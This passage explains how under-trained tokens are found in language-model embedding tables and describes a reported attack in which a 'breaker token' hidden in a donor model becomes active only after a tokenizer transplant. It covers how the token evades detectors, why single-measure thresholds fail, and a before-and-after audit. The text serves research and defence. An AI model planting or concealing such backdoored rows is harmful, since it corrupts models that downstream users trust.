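An embedding table has regularities too, because training changes the rows of common tokens far more than those of rare ones. Land and Bartolo (2024) used this in *Fishing for Magikarp* to find tokens that a model has barely learned. The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that became known for causing strange answers in some models. Such tokens exist because developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they train the model on, so a string that is common in the first collection may be almost absent from the second.

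Land and Bartolo designed their method to find accidental faults, not tampering. It first sets aside tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text and tokens that contain incomplete characters. It then ranks the rest by one of two indicators, depending on whether the model's input and output embeddings share weights.

If the embedding table and output matrix are separate, the indicator is the length of the token's embedding row. If a token never occurs in training, its row keeps its initial values and is usually short. If the developers use weight decay, a common technique that makes all weights slightly smaller at each step, the row shrinks towards zero.

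In a tied model, length is less useful because every row also affects the output, so training changes all of them. At each step, the model learns to give low scores to tokens that are not the right continuation. For unused tokens this is always the case, so their rows all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused to get a reference row u, then calculate how far the direction of each other row e differs from it:

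distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

Here e · u is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |e| and |u| are the lengths of the rows. The distance is 0 if the rows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The reference row comes from the model under inspection, so the user needs no other copy.

Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so the method tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token. If a suspect token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, the method counts the token as confirmed.

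On OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data, the researchers ran the repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens, and 191 failed. Testing only the top 993 candidates, about a fiftieth of the tokens, found 175 of the 191, or 92%. The indicators also correlated closely with each token's frequency in the training data. The number of confirmed tokens varied widely between models, from 6 in Jamba v0.1 to 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B.

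Tampering doesn't always leave this kind of trace. The row that Yang and colleagues altered had a normal length, and Huang and colleagues' word swaps don't change the embedding table.

Unusual tokens are also too common to be evidence of an attack. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one test on 22,026 of its 128,256 tokens (17.17%), and Qwen3.8-27B did so on 29,451 (11.86%). These rates are higher than Land and Bartolo's partly because counting characters is a demanding test. Still, someone looking for one altered token in Llama would have to find it among about 22,000 harmless failures.

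Removing every suspicious token causes new faults. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce the failing tokens in Llama, 37% of those tokens passed the tests, but 9.7% of the previously passing tokens failed. The overall failure rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from it.

### A token that becomes active in another model

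Developers sometimes combine models with different vocabularies through a tokenizer transplant, which adds the donor model's tokens to the base model. Common tools calculate the new embedding rows using the tokens the two models share.

Suppose both models have "warm" and "cold" but only the donor has "lukewarm". The software looks for a mixture of the donor's rows for shared tokens that reproduces its row for "lukewarm", then mixes the base's rows for those same tokens in the same proportions.

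| Token | Row in the donor | Row in the base |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 4, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
| cold | 0, 4 | −2, 2, 1 |
| lukewarm | 2, 2 | 0, 2, 1 (calculated) |

In the donor model, half of the row for "warm" plus half of the row for "cold" gives the new token's row, so the base model's row for that token is made from half of its own "warm" row and half of its own "cold" row. The two models' rows can have different numbers of entries because only the proportions are copied. A real transplant may mix the rows of 64 shared tokens for each new token.

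The proportions may not have the same effect in both models, because each model arranges the shared tokens differently. A mixture that gives an unremarkable row in the donor can give a very influential one in the base. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that an attacker can exploit this. The attacker adds one "breaker token", with its own row, to the donor's vocabulary and leaves the donor's original weights unchanged. The token seldom or never appears in the donor's output, but after the transplant it keeps appearing in the base model's. The attacker has to read the base model's published weights to design the row, but doesn't have to alter them or access the user's computer.

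In hardware Trojan terms, the transplant is the trigger. Rare-trigger testing of the donor can't supply it, because no input to the donor performs a transplant. At best, the tester would occasionally see the token in an answer.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the token appeared on three sets of 256 prompts: general instructions, questions about a passage, and school mathematics problems. The emission rate is the share of answers, each up to 256 tokens long, that contain the token at least once. They used five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and tested each as a donor to every other base model, which makes 20 pairs.

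In the May 2026 version of the paper, 10 of the 20 pairs had an emission rate of at least 50% in the base and at most 5% in the donor. Lowering the base threshold to 20% raises the count to 13. Both counts use the highest rate among the three sets of prompts. This makes the test strict about whether the token stays hidden in the donor but generous about its effect in the base, where reaching the threshold on one set is enough.

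The attack therefore stayed below 50% in half the pairs under these conditions, but an attacker can choose a favourable pair. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used one donor, Gemma 2 2B, with 13 base models from five families. The average emission rate exceeded 99% in eight base models and 68% in ten, and never exceeded 3% in the donor. Each base model needed its own breaker row. The researchers conclude that one donor could carry rows for many popular models, although their reported results are for one row per base model.

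The attacker also chooses the token's text, which might be an insult or a tag that identifies the model. The damage depends on how often the token interrupts the answer, as three pairs show. An automatic scorer rated the output's coherence from 0 to 1.

| Base | Donor | Answers containing the token | Share of output tokens | Coherence, clean transplant | Coherence, with breaker token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
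| SmolLM2 1.7B | Qwen2 0.5B | 100% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3B | Qwen2 0.5B | 65.8% | 9.4% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ministral 3B | Gemma 2 9B | 96.5% | 23.5% | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The first model produced only the breaker token. The other two still wrote mostly readable answers. The coherence scores are a weak guide because the scorer gave 0.62 to output that repeated a single token.

Further processing of the base model may not remove the token. Fine-tuning with an adapter suppressed it mainly on prompts similar to the training examples. When the two fine-tuned models continued Wikipedia passages, they still emitted it at a rate above 87%. Merging the affected model with a clean one, by averaging their weights or by two other methods, left the rate at 99.6 to 100%. The clean model has no row for the new token, so the merging software copies the row from the affected one.

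An exact comparison of the donor with its publisher's original would reveal the added token. Counting the tokens would be less reliable, because many vocabularies contain unused entries that an attacker could take over. Without a trusted copy of the donor, a user can examine only the values in the token's embedding row.

### Why a threshold on one number fails

Liu and colleagues checked their 20 breaker tokens with a version of the Magikarp method that uses two criteria. The first flags a token if its row points in nearly the same direction as the rows of unused tokens, and it missed all 20. The second flags the shortest 1% of rows, and it caught five.

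The researchers treat the five hits as incidental because a short row indicates poor training rather than an attack. They add that an attacker could control the row's length. For a user, catching five out of 20 is better than nothing, but the same criterion would also flag about 1,280 harmless tokens in a vocabulary the size of Llama 3.1's. They describe the test without Land and Bartolo's final step, in which the model has to repeat the token. That step might have caught some breaker tokens, but along with a large group of tokens that fail for innocent reasons.

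They then proved a limit that applies to any detector of this type, whatever it measures. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The detector calculates one number from each row, such as its length, and flags the row if the number falls within a fixed set of values.
- The attacker can still vary the malicious row after making it inactive in the donor and active in the base.
- These variations let the attacker give the detector's number any value within a certain range.

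Let ε be the share of ordinary tokens whose numbers lie outside the attacker's range, δ the share of malicious rows the detector misses, and F the share of ordinary tokens it wrongly flags. Then the attacker can choose malicious rows for which

F ≥ 1 − δ − ε

The attacker does this by choosing values as often as they occur among the ordinary tokens in the range. The malicious rows then look almost the same to the detector as ordinary ones. If the detector flags 90% of the malicious rows, the share of ordinary tokens it flags must be within ε of 90%.

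For example, if 5% of ordinary tokens lie outside the range and the detector misses 10% of malicious rows, it wrongly flags at least 85% of ordinary tokens, or about 109,000 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Thresholds for chips also trade false alarms against missed Trojans, but a foundry usually can't make a Trojan's effect exactly match the measurements most common among clean chips.

The strength of the result depends on its third assumption. If the attacker's range covered a third of the ordinary tokens, ε would be two thirds, and a detector that missed 10% of malicious rows might wrongly flag as few as 23% of ordinary ones. The proof does not give a value of ε for any real model. The five short rows also show that the breaker tokens in the experiment were not all well disguised. But a separate check measured how much of each row lay outside the donor's main directions of variation, and on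 that measure the breaker tokens were among the most typical.

Combining several measurements may help, but the proof still applies if the attacker can control all of them together. It is an open question whether an attacker can do this for a useful combination of measurements.

The formula also shows why a trusted copy helps so much when someone has overwritten an existing row. The detector's number could then be each row's distance from the same row in the trusted copy, which is zero for every unaltered token and above zero for every altered one. All ordinary tokens lie outside the attacker's range, so ε is 1 and the formula no longer requires any false alarms.

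### Comparing the model before and after a transplant

Since the row's values may not give the token away, Liu and colleagues recommend checking what the base model does after the transplant. They propose an audit that runs the same varied prompts through the model before and after and compares how often each token appears. For a token t, the change is

Δ(t) = emission rate after − emission rate before

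The auditor ranks all tokens by this change. Liu and colleagues expect an untampered transplant to produce small shifts across many related tokens, but a breaker token should appear as a large rise in one token, often where it makes no sense. They also suggest giving the model an almost empty prompt, changing how randomly it picks tokens, and checking whether a suspicious token persists when the topic changes. If one token dominates unrelated answers, the user should discard the donor and start again with a trusted source or another transplant method.

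The paper presents the audit as a set of guidelines and gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Its measurements of breaker tokens suggest that the audit would catch the strongest ones. With 256 prompts, a token with an emission rate of 50% would appear in about 128 answers, but one with a rate of 1% would appear in only two or three, which might be no more often than a legitimate new token would.

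Legitimate new tokens complicate the comparison because the base model lacked them too, so their emission rate before the transplant was also zero. A large rise is therefore suspicious only if the token appears more often than its meaning justifies. The auditor might use the donor's emission rate as a guide, but the transplant may also change how often harmless tokens appear.

Liu and colleagues do prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the check. The auditor runs the model on test prompts and counts how often it gives a new token a probability of at least q. If this happens at a share d or more of the positions where the model picks a token, the auditor rejects the new row. For any token that passes, the emission rate in answers of T tokens is at most

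1 − (1 − q)^T + dT

With q and d both set to 0.0001 and answers of 256 tokens, the limit is about 5%. Raising q to 1% raises the limit to over 92%, which is almost no protection. But the stricter setting would reject any useful new token that the model rightly predicts more than once in 10,000 positions. The guarantee also assumes that the token is no more likely in real use than it was on the test prompts, which may not hold for a token triggered by an unusual topic.

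The auditor needs the base model from before the transplant as a golden reference, but doesn't need a trusted copy of the donor. The auditor again has to separate expected changes from suspicious ones. Anyone who carries out a transplant already has the base model, but someone who downloads the finished model first has to find out which base it came from and get that base from a source they trust. If the base already contained a token that appeared too often, the token would still do so after the transplant, and the audit would show no change.
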